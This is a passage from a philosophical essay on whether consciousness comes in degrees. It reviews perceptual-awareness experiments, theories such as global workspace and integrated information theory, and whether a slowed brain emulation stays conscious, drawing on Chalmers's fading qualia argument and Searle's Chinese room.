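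The case against degrees of consciousness in general is weaker. Lee replies that many properties, such as size, health and athleticism, have several dimensions and still come in degrees. One suitcase can be longer than another but not as deep, yet some suitcases are plainly bigger than others. So the many dimensions of consciousness don't rule out that one being is more conscious than another.

Some dimensions may also have nothing to do with degree. Lee's list includes velocity, which has a direction as well as a speed, and a plane's direction doesn't make it faster or slower. The lamp's colour might be like direction, and so might the difference between seeing and hearing. If Lee's distinction between the light and the room is sound, the dimensions that concern the contents of experience belong to the room. A dreamer and a sedated man might have experiences that differ greatly in phenomenal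 character but have exactly the same degree of subjectivity.

### Profiles with no overall ranking

Similar difficulties arise when we compare species. Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton, in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020), propose giving each species a profile along five dimensions in place of a position on a ladder:

- *Perceptual richness* is how much detail an animal experiences through a particular sense. It can be high for smell and low for sight.
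- *Evaluative richness* is how finely its experiences vary in how good or bad they feel.
- *Unity* is how far its experiences at one moment belong to a single point of view. An octopus might score low, because its arms contain much of its nervous system and can act with some independence.
- *Temporality* is how far its experiences join up over time, including through memory of the past and planning for the future.
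- *Selfhood* is how far it is aware of itself as distinct from the world around it.

These dimensions are meant to guide experiments. In a 1998 experiment relevant to temporality, Clayton and the psychologist Anthony Dickinson let scrub-jays hide both worms and peanuts. The birds prefer worms, but they had learned that worms go bad after some days. When allowed to recover their food after four hours, they searched mostly where they had hidden worms, but after about five days they searched mostly where they had hidden peanuts. So they seemed to remember what they had hidden, where, and how long ago. This is good evidence about their memory but weaker evidence about their experience, because the jays might use such memories without consciously reliving anything.

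Suppose we could measure all five dimensions from 0 to 10, and that two imaginary animals had these scores:

| Dimension | Animal A | Animal B |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | 8 | 4 |
| Evaluative richness | 3 | 5 |
| Unity | 4 | 4 |
| Temporality | 2 | 7 |
| Selfhood | 1 | 3 |
| Sum | 18 | 23 |

Animal A sees the world in great detail but lives mostly in the present. Animal B sees less, but it remembers more and has subtler feelings. If we add up their scores, B leads 23 to 18. But perception may be more central to consciousness than memory is. If we count perceptual richness three times, A leads 34 to 31, even though only the weights have changed.

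The scales are also arbitrary. Nothing makes a 7 for temporality equal to a 7 for perceptual richness, since the two dimensions have no common unit. At best, we might know how animals rank within each dimension, but we couldn't tell from those rankings alone whether A's advantage in perception outweighs B's advantages elsewhere.

Decathlon scoring has the same problem, because there is no natural way to compare a long jump with a javelin throw. Organisers use a table to convert each result into points. A different table could produce a different winner, and nobody thinks that one of the tables reveals the true amount of athletic ability. Perhaps no set of weights reveals the true amount of consciousness either. A theory of consciousness might still give us a reason to use particular weights, but until we have such a reason we can't rank A and B.

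We can make some comparisons without choosing weights for the dimensions. A third animal with scores of 3, 2, 3, 1 and 0, in the order of the table, would be below both A and B on every dimension, so it would come last however we weighted them, as long as each dimension counted for something. The profiles therefore allow a partial ranking, in which some animals are above others and some pairs can't be ranked.

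Birch, Schnell and Clayton conclude that there is no single scale along which species are more or less conscious. This is reasonable as a claim about the overall character of animals' experiences, but it doesn't settle whether subjectivity comes in degrees, because at least most of the five dimensions describe what an animal's experience is like rather than what makes the animal conscious at all. Even the third animal might be fully conscious but have a poor and simple experience, as Hohwy would presumably say.

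### What would count as a degree of consciousness?

For one being to be more conscious than another, on Lee's account, is for it to have more of whatever consciousness is. This suggests two tests for any property that might measure degrees of consciousness:

1. A being has more than none of the property if and only if it is conscious.
2. Having some of the property is what being conscious consists in, so the property isn't just a feature that experiences happen to have.

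Lee's own example of a failure is the size of the room. Suppose size stands for a mind's capacity, such as how much it can remember. An unlit room still has a size, so if size measured degrees of consciousness, a being could have some degree of consciousness even though there was nothing it was like to be that being, which makes no sense. So memory capacity fails the first test. How much pain someone feels fails it for the opposite reason, because a person in no pain can still be conscious.

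The number of things someone experiences is a harder case. Every conscious being experiences at least one thing and no unconscious being experiences any, so this number passes the first test. It is also roughly what Hohwy means by how much someone is conscious of. But a father of four isn't more of a father than a father of one, because each child makes him a father in the same way. Similarly, if a man at a concert hears ten instruments and his neighbour notices only three, the man has more experiences, but each of them may be conscious in the same way. The number therefore seems to fail the second test, although the test is hard to apply, because we have to know what consciousness is before we can tell a greater degree of it from a greater number of things experienced.

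To find a property that passes both tests, we need to assume a theory of consciousness. Suppose that consciousness consists in making information available across the mind, and that any amount of this is enough for some experience. Then how widely a being shares information across its mind is a property that passes both tests. A being that shares none isn't conscious, a being that shares some is, and a being that shares information more widely has more of what consciousness consists in. If this theory is true, one being can be more conscious than another.

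The answer may be different if another theory is true. Suppose being conscious means having an immaterial soul, and nobody can have more or less than one whole soul. Then the same wide sharing of information might make a being cleverer but couldn't make it more conscious. This is why Lee says the answer depends on which theory is correct. He thinks most theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees, but he doesn't claim to know that any creature is more conscious than another, since we don't yet know what consciousness is.

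To apply the tests to a theory, we must first identify which part of it corresponds to the light. Lee gives two examples. Global workspace theory treats consciousness as a kind of container for information. The container corresponds to the light, and its contents are part of the room. Adding to the contents makes experience richer, but a creature is more conscious only if it is somehow more of a container. On higher-order theories, a conscious being has mental states that represent its other mental states, such as an awareness of its own seeing. The awareness corresponds to the light, and what the being is aware of is part of the room. Such a theory implies degrees of consciousness only if the awareness itself can be greater or smaller.

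It also matters whether a theory includes a threshold. Schwitzgebel's argument for borderline cases relied on the idea that a being is conscious when it has *enough* of some graded feature. The amount of such a feature fails the first test, because a being just below the threshold has plenty of it and feels nothing. Counting only the amount above the threshold may not help either. If the pass mark in an exam is 50, a student with 90 and a student with 55 have both simply passed, even though one passed by more. A theory with a threshold could therefore allow borderline cases of consciousness without making any being more conscious than another.

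Without a threshold, any amount of the feature is enough for some experience. This easily allows for degrees of consciousness, but it again implies that a thermostat is conscious, because a thermostat shares information about the temperature with a boiler. The theorist can avoid this by requiring the information to reach systems for memory, reasoning and planning. But then she has to say how much of each a creature needs, and any minimum she chooses reintroduces a threshold.

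## What do experiments and scientific theories say about sudden and gradual awareness?

If a word stays on a screen for half a second, people see it, and if it disappears quickly enough, they don't. Psychologists disagree about whether people can half see a word shown for a length of time in between, or whether they always either see it or miss it completely. The leading scientific theories of consciousness make different predictions about this. Lee argues that we need to know which theory is correct before we can say whether one being is ever more conscious than another, so experiments like these might help.

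### The attentional blink and the awareness scale

In some experiments, people watch strings of letters flash up one after another in the same place and look out for two targets. If the second target comes soon after the first, they often miss it, even though they are looking straight at it. Psychologists call this the attentional blink, and the usual explanation is that attention is still taken up by the first target. With a longer gap, people will probably see both. An experimenter can therefore make the second target easier or harder to see by changing only the gap.

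In *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?*, Sergent and Dehaene (2004) used the attentional blink to test whether people ever partly see a word. The first target was the string "OXXO" or "XOOX", and the second was a number word hidden among strings of consonants. Participants rated how visible the number word was by moving a cursor along a 21-position scale labelled only at its ends, and they mostly used the ends. When a word appeared during the blink, they either identified it just as well as a word shown outside the blink or didn't detect it at all.

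A later experiment found the same result without the blink. In *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007) showed twelve people a digit and then a mask, a pattern that makes the digit harder to see the sooner it follows. Visibility ratings went above a quarter of the scale on only 0.3% of trials with no digit, and on 97.4% of trials with the longest delay before the mask. At the delays in between, the ratings clustered at zero and at the maximum. The share of trials on which people saw the digit rose fastest between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds.

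In *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard, Rote and colleagues (2006) reported an experiment that suggested, contrary to Sergent and Dehaene, that awareness is gradual. Participants judged the orientation of simple textures shown for different lengths of time. They rated their experience on the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which has four labelled points: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. In an earlier experiment by Overgaard and other colleagues, participants invented their own categories to describe their experience of briefly flashed shapes, and all of them ended up with four.

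People used all four points, and their ratings rose steadily as the textures stayed up longer. Windey, Vermeiren and colleagues (2014) report in *The graded and dichotomous nature of visual awareness* that each extra 10 milliseconds made one of the top two ratings four times more likely (presumably in terms of odds, since a chance of one in two can't quadruple). Accuracy also differed from one point on the scale to the next, which suggests that people who reported a brief glimpse had picked up more than those who reported nothing, and less than those who reported a clear view.

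### How a scale or an average can mislead

A steady rise in average ratings is weak evidence that awareness is gradual, because all-or-nothing awareness can produce the same rise. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate the visibility of a word from 0 to 10, ten times at each display duration. Ana always sees the word either perfectly or not at all, and a longer display only makes her more likely to see it. Ben always sees something, and a longer display makes it clearer.

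| Display time | Ana's ten ratings | Ana's average | Ben's ten ratings | Ben's average | Ben's answer to "Did you see it?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | one 10, nine 0s | 1 | all 1s | 1 | No |
| 30 ms | three 10s, seven 0s | 3 | all 3s | 3 | No |
| 40 ms | five 10s, five 0s | 5 | all 5s | 5 | No |
| 50 ms | seven 10s, three 0s | 7 | all 7s | 7 | Yes |
| 60 ms | nine 10s, one 0 | 9 | all 9s | 9 | Yes |

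Ana and Ben have the same averages, so a graph of the averages would make her sudden awareness look as gradual as his. The last column shows how yes-or-no answers can cause the opposite mistake. If Ben says yes only when his rating would be above 5, his gradual awareness seems to switch on between 40 and 50 milliseconds. Averaging over people can also hide sudden changes. If every participant switches abruptly from not seeing to seeing, but each at a different display time, the group average rises gradually.

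It is better to look at the spread of individual ratings, as Sergent and Dehaene did. But the scale might affect the spread. It is hard to tell position 12 from position 13 when neither has a label, and someone who holds down a key to move a cursor may end up at one end. Sergent and Dehaene checked for this in a second experiment, where participants used the same scale to rate number words that appeared for between 14 and 86 milliseconds before a mask. This time the ratings clustered around a single average, which rose when the words were shown for longer. So the 21-point scale doesn't force people into all-or-none answers.

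The 21-point scale may still push people's ratings slightly towards an all-or-none pattern. Windey and Cleeremans (2015), in *Consciousness as a graded and an all-or-none phenomenon*, report an experiment in which the scale drew extra ratings towards its ends, though probably not enough to turn one broad cluster into two. The four-point scale could have the opposite bias, because people who see four labels may feel they ought to use them all. Pretorius (2014), in *Is Conscious Perception a Continuous or Dichotomous Phenomenon?*, divided 32 people among four scales of different lengths. The length affected the degree of in-between awareness people reported, but not whether they reported any.

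A more serious problem for the all-or-none view is that its best-known result may not be reliable. *Consciousness of targets during the attentional blink* (Nieuwenhuis and de Kleijn, 2010) followed up Sergent and Dehaene's work and did find middling ratings for words in the blink, according to *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence* (2021). Other researchers have found such ratings for shapes, moving dots and faint striped patterns. Researchers still disagree, and *Consciousness Under the Spotlight*, a 2024 review, lists studies on both sides.

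Researchers can avoid rating scales by asking people to reproduce what they saw. In 2014, Asplund and colleagues showed participants a rapid stream of coloured circles with two squares among them, and asked them to report the colour of each square. The researchers used a mixture model, which treats some answers as close to the right colour and the rest as random guesses. When the second square came soon after the first, people seemed to guess its colour more often, but their other answers were no less precise. We would expect this if people either saw the colour or didn't.

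*Theory of Neural Coding Predicts an Upper Bound on Estimates of Memory Variability* (2020) explains this result differently. Even with a long gap between the squares, the near misses were spread almost as widely as the theory allows, so if a short gap weakened the signal, the extra errors could only show up as guesses. In *Perceptual Awareness Occurs Along a Graded Continuum* (2023), Cohen, Keefe and Brady used data from 112 adults to test a model that has no separate category of guesses and in which every answer depends on a signal that can have any strength. The model fitted the data from four kinds of task, including the attentional blink and masking.

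These results remove one argument for sudden awareness, but they don't prove that awareness is gradual. The model describes how much people can report about a colour. A brain could gather information gradually and still produce an experience only once it had gathered enough.

### Colours, words and levels of processing

Windey and Cleeremans think both sides may be right about different stimuli. Most of the evidence for gradual awareness came from colours, shapes and orientations, while most of the evidence for sudden awareness came from digits and words. They propose that awareness is gradual for simple features, which the visual system processes early, and all-or-none for meanings, which it processes later. On their account, you can see a patch of red more or less clearly, but you don't become partly aware of what "BAT" means by making out two of its letters.

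This could explain why Sergent and Dehaene's two experiments had different results. In the blink experiment, participants had to tell a number word from strings of consonants. In the masking experiment, they only had to say how much they had seen, which they could do without reading anything.

To test the idea, Windey, Cleeremans and a colleague showed people coloured digits for between 10 and 80 milliseconds. Participants said whether the digit was red or blue in one half of the experiment, and whether it was smaller or larger than five in the other. With longer exposure, accuracy and visibility both rose more abruptly in the number task, even though the digits were the same. But these were averages, and participants used all four points of the awareness scale in both tasks.

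Windey and colleagues then showed 14 people coloured words, each for 50 milliseconds. Participants named the colour in one task and said whether the word meant an animal or an object in the other. They also rated how fully they had identified the word on a three-point scale. In the meaning task, participants were only guessing when they gave the lowest rating, but were right about 90% of the time when they gave either of the higher ones. So there seemed to be only two states of awareness, even though people reported three. In the colour task, accuracy rose slightly with each rating.

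The first half of this result is quite convincing, but the second half is weak. In the colour task, neither step from one rating to the next made a statistically significant difference to accuracy, and the difference between the lowest and highest ratings fell just short of significance. With so few participants, the data provide little evidence that accuracy rose at all.

There is also a problem with one of Windey and Cleeremans' reasons for their view. They point out that yellow shades gradually into orange, while one letter doesn't shade into another. This shows that colours vary gradually, but awareness of colour might not, because someone could be fully conscious of every shade between yellow and orange.

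The *partial awareness hypothesis*, which Windey and Cleeremans take as their starting point, explains in-between reports without gradual awareness. It holds that a person is either aware or unaware of each feature, letter or word, and that she half-sees a word when she sees only some of its parts. Windey and Cleeremans reply that this works better for words than for a plain patch of colour, which has no obvious parts. They also consider dividing the patch into tiny dots, each of which is either seen or unseen. If that is right, even the most gradual series of ratings could result from many sudden changes in awareness.

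### What a "brief glimpse" might be

Someone who rates a red square as a brief glimpse may be only slightly conscious of the square, or fully conscious of something dim and blurred. *Unconscious categorization of sub-millisecond complex images* points out that current methods can't tell these apart. In Lee's comparison, a faint rating might describe a weak light or a dim object in a well-lit room. The experiments with middling ratings therefore don't show that consciousness itself comes in degrees, although they count against the claim that people see things either perfectly or not at all.

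Ratings that jump suddenly are also hard to interpret. Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, suggests that people may suddenly become able to identify a word or a face while their experience of it develops gradually. Windey and colleagues similarly caution that their work mainly concerns *access consciousness*, the availability of information for report and reasoning. Phenomenal consciousness might not change in step with it.

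The participants in these experiments were also awake all along. Someone who reports no experience of a word still sees the screen and feels the chair under her. At most, the experiments show how one more thing enters the experience of a person who is already conscious, not whether a whole creature can be slightly conscious. Whether people become aware of words suddenly or gradually, a dog could still be more conscious than a snail, or the two could be equally conscious.

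### What the theories imply

We need a theory to apply findings about words on a screen to whole creatures. Global workspace theory offers the clearest prediction about words. When a signal is strong enough and the person attends to it, neurons at the front and back of the brain begin to excite one another and the activity sustains itself, which the theory's supporters call ignition. A weaker signal dies away. In a computer simulation of the attentional blink, the first target occupied the workspace and kept the second one out, and the model predicted an abrupt switch between unseen and seen. Recordings from inside the brain are consistent with the theory. When people consciously saw a word, distant brain areas worked together in a sustained way more than 300 milliseconds after it appeared.

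An imaging experiment by Christensen and colleagues fits the theory less well. They showed people shapes for up to 100 milliseconds. A widespread network, including parts of the front of the brain, was partly active when people reported a glimpse and more active when they reported a clear view. Supporters of ignition could reply that people who reported a glimpse had clearly seen part of a shape.

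Even if ignition brings a signal into the workspace suddenly, the number of systems the signal reaches can still vary, as Schwitzgebel points out. Workspace theory doesn't settle whether a creature with a small workspace is less conscious or is just conscious of fewer things.

In recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme defends, signals from the eye pass from early visual areas to later ones, and experience arises when the later areas send signals back. This can happen within the visual system, without the front of the brain. The returning signals can be strong or weak, last a long or a short time, and involve many areas or only two, so the theory fits gradual awareness well. Lamme has proposed defining consciousness as recurrent processing. Taken literally, this would make a very small loop of neurons slightly conscious, unless we add a threshold.

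Higher-order theories imply that consciousness comes in degrees only if a mind can be more or less aware of its own states, and versions of the theory differ on whether it can. If seeing a word consciously requires a thought such as "I am seeing a word", the change could be sudden, because a person either has the thought or doesn't. If the mind instead estimates how reliable its visual signals are, the estimate can rise gradually. But a low estimate might only make the word seem doubtful or faint, without making the person less conscious of it.

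Some theories make attention an essential part of consciousness. Lopez argues that this link supports degrees of consciousness, since we can pay more or less attention to something. She cites a blink experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues (2022) in which people rated faces on the four-point awareness scale. Higher ratings were more common when the gap between the two targets was longer. If a longer gap leaves more attention for the face, awareness seems to increase with attention.

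Lopez sees that consciousness could require attention, which comes in degrees, without coming in degrees itself. A couple must have known each other for some time to get married, and that time varies, but nobody is more married than anyone else. The argument therefore needs attention to be part of what consciousness is. The two can't be identical, since there is evidence that people sometimes attend to things without being conscious of them. Lopez also admits that the gap might measure how easy the face is to see rather than how much attention it gets. The ratings have the same ambiguity as before, because more attention might produce a clearer experience without making anyone more conscious. The experiment is good evidence that attention affects what people report, but it doesn't establish that attention is part of consciousness.

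Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, has the most direct implications for whole creatures. It uses a quantity called *phi* (Φ), which measures how far a system works as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately. In outline, we calculate phi like this:

1. Work out how much the system's present state narrows down its earlier and later states.
2. Divide the system into parts, replace the signals between them with random noise, and work out how much the parts narrow things down separately.
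3. Find the division that makes the least difference. Phi is the amount lost even then.

Take two switches that each copy the other's last position. If the first is now on and the second off, the first must have been off and the second on. That rules out three of the four possible earlier states, which is 2 bits of information. If we replace the signals between the switches with noise, the present position of each switch no longer reveals anything about its own earlier position. The division loses all the information, so on an early version of the theory phi is 2 bits. If each switch copied its own last position instead, separating them would lose nothing, and phi would be zero. (Later versions use more complicated formulas and give different numbers.)

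On this theory, a system with higher phi is more conscious. But a system is conscious only if its phi is above zero and higher than that of any system that overlaps with it. The second condition prevents each half of your brain from being a separate conscious being inside you. It also means that gradual changes can have sudden effects. Suppose a surgeon cuts the connections between the two halves one at a time, so that the phi of the whole brain slowly falls. When it drops below the phi of one of the halves, the whole brain stops being a single conscious being.

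The theory therefore combines degrees of consciousness with a sharp boundary, as in Lee's comparison with mass. A drawback is that, on this theory, almost any system with the right kind of feedback has a little experience, perhaps including our two switches. In practice, we can't use phi to rank a dog and a snail. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but there are about 4 × 10⁹⁰ ways to divide them into two groups, so nobody could check them one by one.

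## Does a mind stay conscious when it is slowed down?

Scientists developed these theories by studying brains that run at their usual speed. Most of the theories describe how parts of the brain interact, such as by broadcasting a signal or sending one back, and don't specify how long this has to take. So it isn't immediately clear from them whether an emulation at *r* = 1/1000 would be conscious. The answer also depends on how engineers slow the emulation down, which they could do in at least four ways.

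### Four ways to slow a mind

Suppose Nell, an emulation, is watching a basketball game in a virtual world. In the simplest case, engineers slow everything by the same factor, including the game, her neurons and the signals between them. Or they might run each step of the program at full speed and pause before the next, as often happens when many programs share a computer.

Engineers with a slow machine might instead simplify the simulation. They could update Nell's neurons every ten milliseconds of subjective time rather than every millisecond, or replace groups of neurons with a rough summary. She might even run in real time, but only because the program would be doing less computation.

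Finally, they could slow Nell but not the world around her. If she watched a real game through a camera and a microphone at *r* = 1/1000, two hours of play would last about seven subjective seconds. A shout at 200 cycles a second would reach her at 200,000 cycles per subjective second, about ten times the highest frequency a human ear can hear.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines a mind's functional organisation as a set of parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the earlier states of all the parts and on outside input. The definition doesn't specify how long any change of state takes.

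| What the engineers do | Does Nell keep her organisation? | Does she go through the same states? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Nell and her world in proportion | Yes | Yes |
| Pause Nell and her world between steps | Yes | Yes |
| Skip steps or simplify | Not in full detail | Probably not |
| Slow Nell but not the world | Yes | No, because her senses receive different things |

Chalmers holds that two minds have the same experience if they match in enough detail to determine everything they would do or say, so some simplification may not affect experience. But if skipping steps makes Nell muddled or forgetful, we would expect her experience to change too. Sedation resembles this case, so we can learn little from it about a mind that does all the same things slowly.

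### Keeping every ratio the same

Suppose one of Nell's neurons fires only if two signals reach it within 20 milliseconds of each other, and two signals arrive 10 milliseconds apart. At *r* = 1/1000 they arrive 10 seconds apart, but the neuron now allows 20 seconds, so it fires as before. In general, a process that took a time *d* at normal speed now takes *d*/*r*. If one process used to take three times as long as another, it still does:

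(*d*₁/*r*) / (*d*₂/*r*) = *d*₁/*d*₂

Nell's virtual wristwatch and her sense of rhythm slow down with her. Every comparison she can make inside her world comes out the same, so she does and says the same things in the same order. If you ask her at her slowed speed whether the players' shirts still look bright red, she will say that they do.

This partly answers the worry that signals in a brain may have to arrive within a fixed number of milliseconds of each other. If they have to because a neuron would otherwise fail to fire, the time limit lengthens in proportion as everything else slows. Proportional slowing could end Nell's experience only if the laws connecting brains with experience included a fixed length of time that did not depend on the neurons.

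Some properties do depend on absolute speed. If every molecule in a cup of hot tea moved at a tenth of its usual speed, the tea would be extremely cold. A sum, however, is the same whether a clerk takes a second or a week to do it. We can't tell from Nell's unchanged reports whether experience depends on speed, as heat does, or is independent of it, as arithmetic is.

### The fading qualia argument

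Chalmers thinks that anything with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious being, and in matching states, has exactly the same kind of experience. Philosophers call this *substrate independence*, because it implies that what a mind is made of doesn't matter in itself. His best-known argument for it is about *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

Assume that he is wrong, and that a robot made of silicon chips could have the organisation of a man at a basketball game and feel nothing. The argument then goes like this:

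1. We could turn the man into the robot by replacing his neurons one at a time, each with a chip that does the same job.
2. His organisation would never change, so he would behave in the same way throughout. But by the end he would feel nothing.
3. So his experience would either disappear suddenly or fade.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would wipe out a vivid experience. No known law of nature has a jump like this, and any point for it would be arbitrary.
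5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe, who saw tepid pink where the man had seen bright red. Joe would still say and judge that the red was bright. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he felt.
6. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the robot is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers claims only that Joe is very unlikely to be possible under the laws of nature, not that he is a contradiction. Ordinary fading is different because the person's abilities fade too. Someone falling asleep, for example, doesn't usually keep insisting that she is wide awake.

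The philosopher John Searle suggested that Joe might know he was going blind and listen in horror as his own voice said "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that such horror would require some change in how Joe's brain works, and there has been none.

The argument is most open to doubt at step 5. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, criticises a related argument in which a person's experience switches between red and blue. He thinks introspection might well miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain kept receiving exactly the same input from the back. Ned Block makes a related objection to the claim that Joe's mind is in good working order. Chalmers infers this from Joe's organisation, but the dispute is about whether a mind with that organisation could be out of touch with its experience.

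### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, resists the argument without claiming that Joe is wrong about his experience. He considers the view that an experience is a pattern of activity in living brain tissue. It is vague how much of a system has to be living tissue for its activity to count as brain activity. On this view, halfway through the replacements, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the man's original, vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such as a faded experience of tepid pink.

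Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anyone else there.

Someone might object that even vague words have hidden sharp boundaries, in which case replacing one particular neuron would end Joe's experience. Mogensen thinks we could accept that conclusion. Suppose someone writes a sentence about a man's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter until there is no sentence left, but the socks it describes never get paler. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience could weaken gradually while its content stayed vivid to the end.

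But suppose surgeons replace all of Joe's visual neurons first. We might expect him to lose his visual experience without noticing, which would bring back the original problem. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on *holism*, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. On this view, neither Joe's seeing nor his hearing could stay conscious without the other.

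Holism is controversial, but Chalmers accepts it with some caveats. Some philosophers reject it because they prefer theories like Lamme's, which say that activity at the back of the brain can be conscious even when the person can't report it. These theories make it easier to believe that a rational person could be wrong about what he experiences, so they weaken step 5 anyway.

Mogensen's reply therefore lets people who believe consciousness needs living tissue keep that belief, but gives nobody else a reason to adopt it. Antony and Simon couldn't accept the version with the statue, because they deny that experience has borderline cases.

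### Slowing Nell by one per cent at a time

Chalmers discusses speed only briefly, as a small loophole in a second argument, in which he imagines a switch that swaps part of someone's brain for a silicon circuit and back again. The test doesn't work if the circuit runs at a different speed from the rest of the brain. He says we could still perform it on a slowed-down version of the whole system, which leaves open, at most, the possibility that a change of speed alone might change what someone experiences. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed to do this when nothing else could.

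Neither he nor Mogensen works through the earlier case of an emulation that slows down in tiny steps, so the version here is new, modelled on the replacement of neurons. Engineers slow Nell and her virtual world by 1% at a time. After about 2,900 reductions, each millisecond of her activity takes more than a century of clock time, but she still says the same things about the game. Suppose she is conscious at the start and feels nothing at the end.

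If slowing Nell down ended her consciousness, then either a single 1% reduction in speed would wipe out a vivid experience, or at some speed she would see pink and sincerely call it bright red. Chalmers could say that this is as implausible as before. He should then conclude that she is fully conscious even when a single thought takes her many thousands of years.

Mogensen's reply is harder to adapt. It requires a vague condition for consciousness that Nell gradually stops meeting. When neurons are replaced, that condition can be having a brain made of living tissue. But a biological theorist would deny that Nell was ever conscious, so we have to imagine slowing every process in a living brain instead. That brain is still made of living tissue at every speed. The theorist would have to add that activity counts as the right kind only if it is fast enough, just as a couple can waltz slowly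 but presumably can't waltz at one step a year. She would also need the same minimum speed for every part of experience, or the slowed person might lose sight before hearing without noticing.

This position is consistent, but so far we have no reason to believe that there is a minimum speed. It is also consistent to say, following Schwitzgebel or Block, that Nell's experience might fade without her noticing. Doubts about introspection weaken the case for thinking that she stays conscious, but they don't suggest that slowing a mind makes its experience fade.

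### Keeping up with the world

Timothy van Gelder and Robert Port offered one reason to think that speed matters. In the 1990s they defended a *dynamical* approach to the mind, which treats thinking as a continuous process in which brain, body and surroundings constantly influence one another, rather than as a series of separate steps. On this approach, the timing of a mind's states is essential, so a model that gives only their order is incomplete. For example, a woman running to catch a ball keeps adjusting her path as she watches it, and she can miss the ball if an adjustment comes a second late.

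*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar objection in its survey of reasons to doubt that digital computers could be conscious. Standard models of computation represent the number of steps but not how long each one takes. But the philosophers Ritchie and Klein argue that in real-time computing, correct timing is part of the task. For example, an airbag controller fails if it sends the right signal a minute after the crash. Campero and colleagues think this calls for a richer idea of computation, but doesn't require giving up the view that consciousness depends on computation.

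They also describe a stronger claim by Landgrebe and Smith, that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which digital computers can at best approximate. If that is right, Nell's consciousness is in doubt at any speed.

The point about timing matters most when the world keeps its usual pace. Nell can't catch a real ball at *r* = 1/1000. But if the ball and her hand slow down with her, they influence her brain and each other just as they did before. Dreamers have experiences with little contact with their surroundings, so running slower than the world might leave Nell's experience chaotic or empty without ending it. Engineers could also record the real game and play it back at her pace, and she would miss only the chance to respond while it was being played.

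### Does integrated information have a speed?

Integrated information theory gives time a more definite role. To calculate phi, we have to choose which parts to include and the length of time over which to measure causes and effects. According to the theory, the length that counts is the one that gives the highest phi. For human experience, this might be about a tenth of a second.

This probably isn't a speed limit, although it looks like one. If the two switches that each copy the other's last position do so once a second, phi measured over one second is 2 bits on the early version of the theory. If they copy each other once an hour instead, each stays where it is during almost any given second. Separating them would lose nothing over that second, so phi is zero. Measured over an hour, though, phi is still 2 bits, so the length of time that counts has grown from a second to an hour. If brains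 are like the switches in this respect, slowing every part of a brain by the same factor would make its moments of experience longer by the clock without making it less conscious.

The theory gives more reason to doubt that Nell is conscious because of her hardware than because of her speed. Campero and colleagues explain that, on this theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes inside a machine, whatever program it is running. In a conventional computer, everything passes through components such as a serial processor, which keeps phi low at every level of description. Nell would then have no experience even at full speed.

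### A calculation that takes centuries

Many people find it absurd that someone working through Nell's program with pencil and paper for centuries could give anyone else a headache. Searle (1980) relied on a similar intuition in *Minds, Brains and Programs*. He imagined a man alone in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules for manipulating symbols. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

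Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted the essay in their book *The Mind's I*, followed by a reply. Hofstadter's reply treats the room as one of many thought experiments that we could produce by turning five knobs:

- the material of the simulation, such as neurons, water pipes or paper
- how finely it copies the brain
- its physical size
- the size and nature of the "demon" who carries out the steps
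- the speed at which the demon works

The detail knob corresponds to simplifying Nell's program, and the speed knob to running it slowly. Searle's Chinese room sets the speed very low. Hofstadter imagines the simulated Chinese speaker as a woman and observes that we can hardly identify with her when her answers arrive "at the rate of one per century (with luck)". We identify with the man in the room because he is our size and works at our pace.

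(Hofstadter also complained that Searle makes what might be billions of pages of symbols sound like very little. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett admitted that the reply had misquoted Searle as saying "a few slips of paper".)

Hofstadter then borrows a case from the philosopher John Haugeland. A woman's neurons can no longer pass signals to one another, so a tiny, extremely fast demon does it for them and never falls behind. Searle accepted that she still understands, because her neurons keep the right causal powers and just need some help. Hofstadter imagines enlarging her brain to the size of the Earth and slowing the demon to a human pace. He argues that if we thought the woman understood before these changes, we should still think so.

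Hofstadter's knobs don't refute Searle, who could say that a huge, slow brain made of neurons understands and that a pile of paper doesn't. But he would then be objecting to the paper rather than the slowness. The knobs do show a weakness in the intuition about the centuries of pencil work, because that case changes the material, size and speed all at once. To test speed alone, we should imagine a living brain and its surroundings slowing down together.

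Our intuitions about whether a slowed-down mind is conscious may be unreliable, because our sense of whether something has a mind seems to depend partly on whether it moves at our pace. A bean shoot looks motionless as it grows towards a cane, but in a sped-up film it seems to be searching for something, even though the film doesn't give the plant a mind.

Chalmers accepts that a brain simulated with pencil and paper could be conscious. He imagines little workers replacing the neurons, then fewer and fewer workers sharing the tasks and keeping written records, until one worker does everything. In his view, if the causes and effects among the marks on the paper preserve the brain's organisation, the whole system has the brain's experiences, although the worker doesn't.

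In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik considers a machine that performs only one operation every million years. He thinks it could be conscious if it ran the right algorithm, because the mind it produced couldn't tell what it was running on. In 2016 he added that it is hard to say what "telling" means here. The argument also doesn't show that the machine produces a mind, because if it produced no experience, nobody would be there to notice the difference.

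### What is true during a pause?

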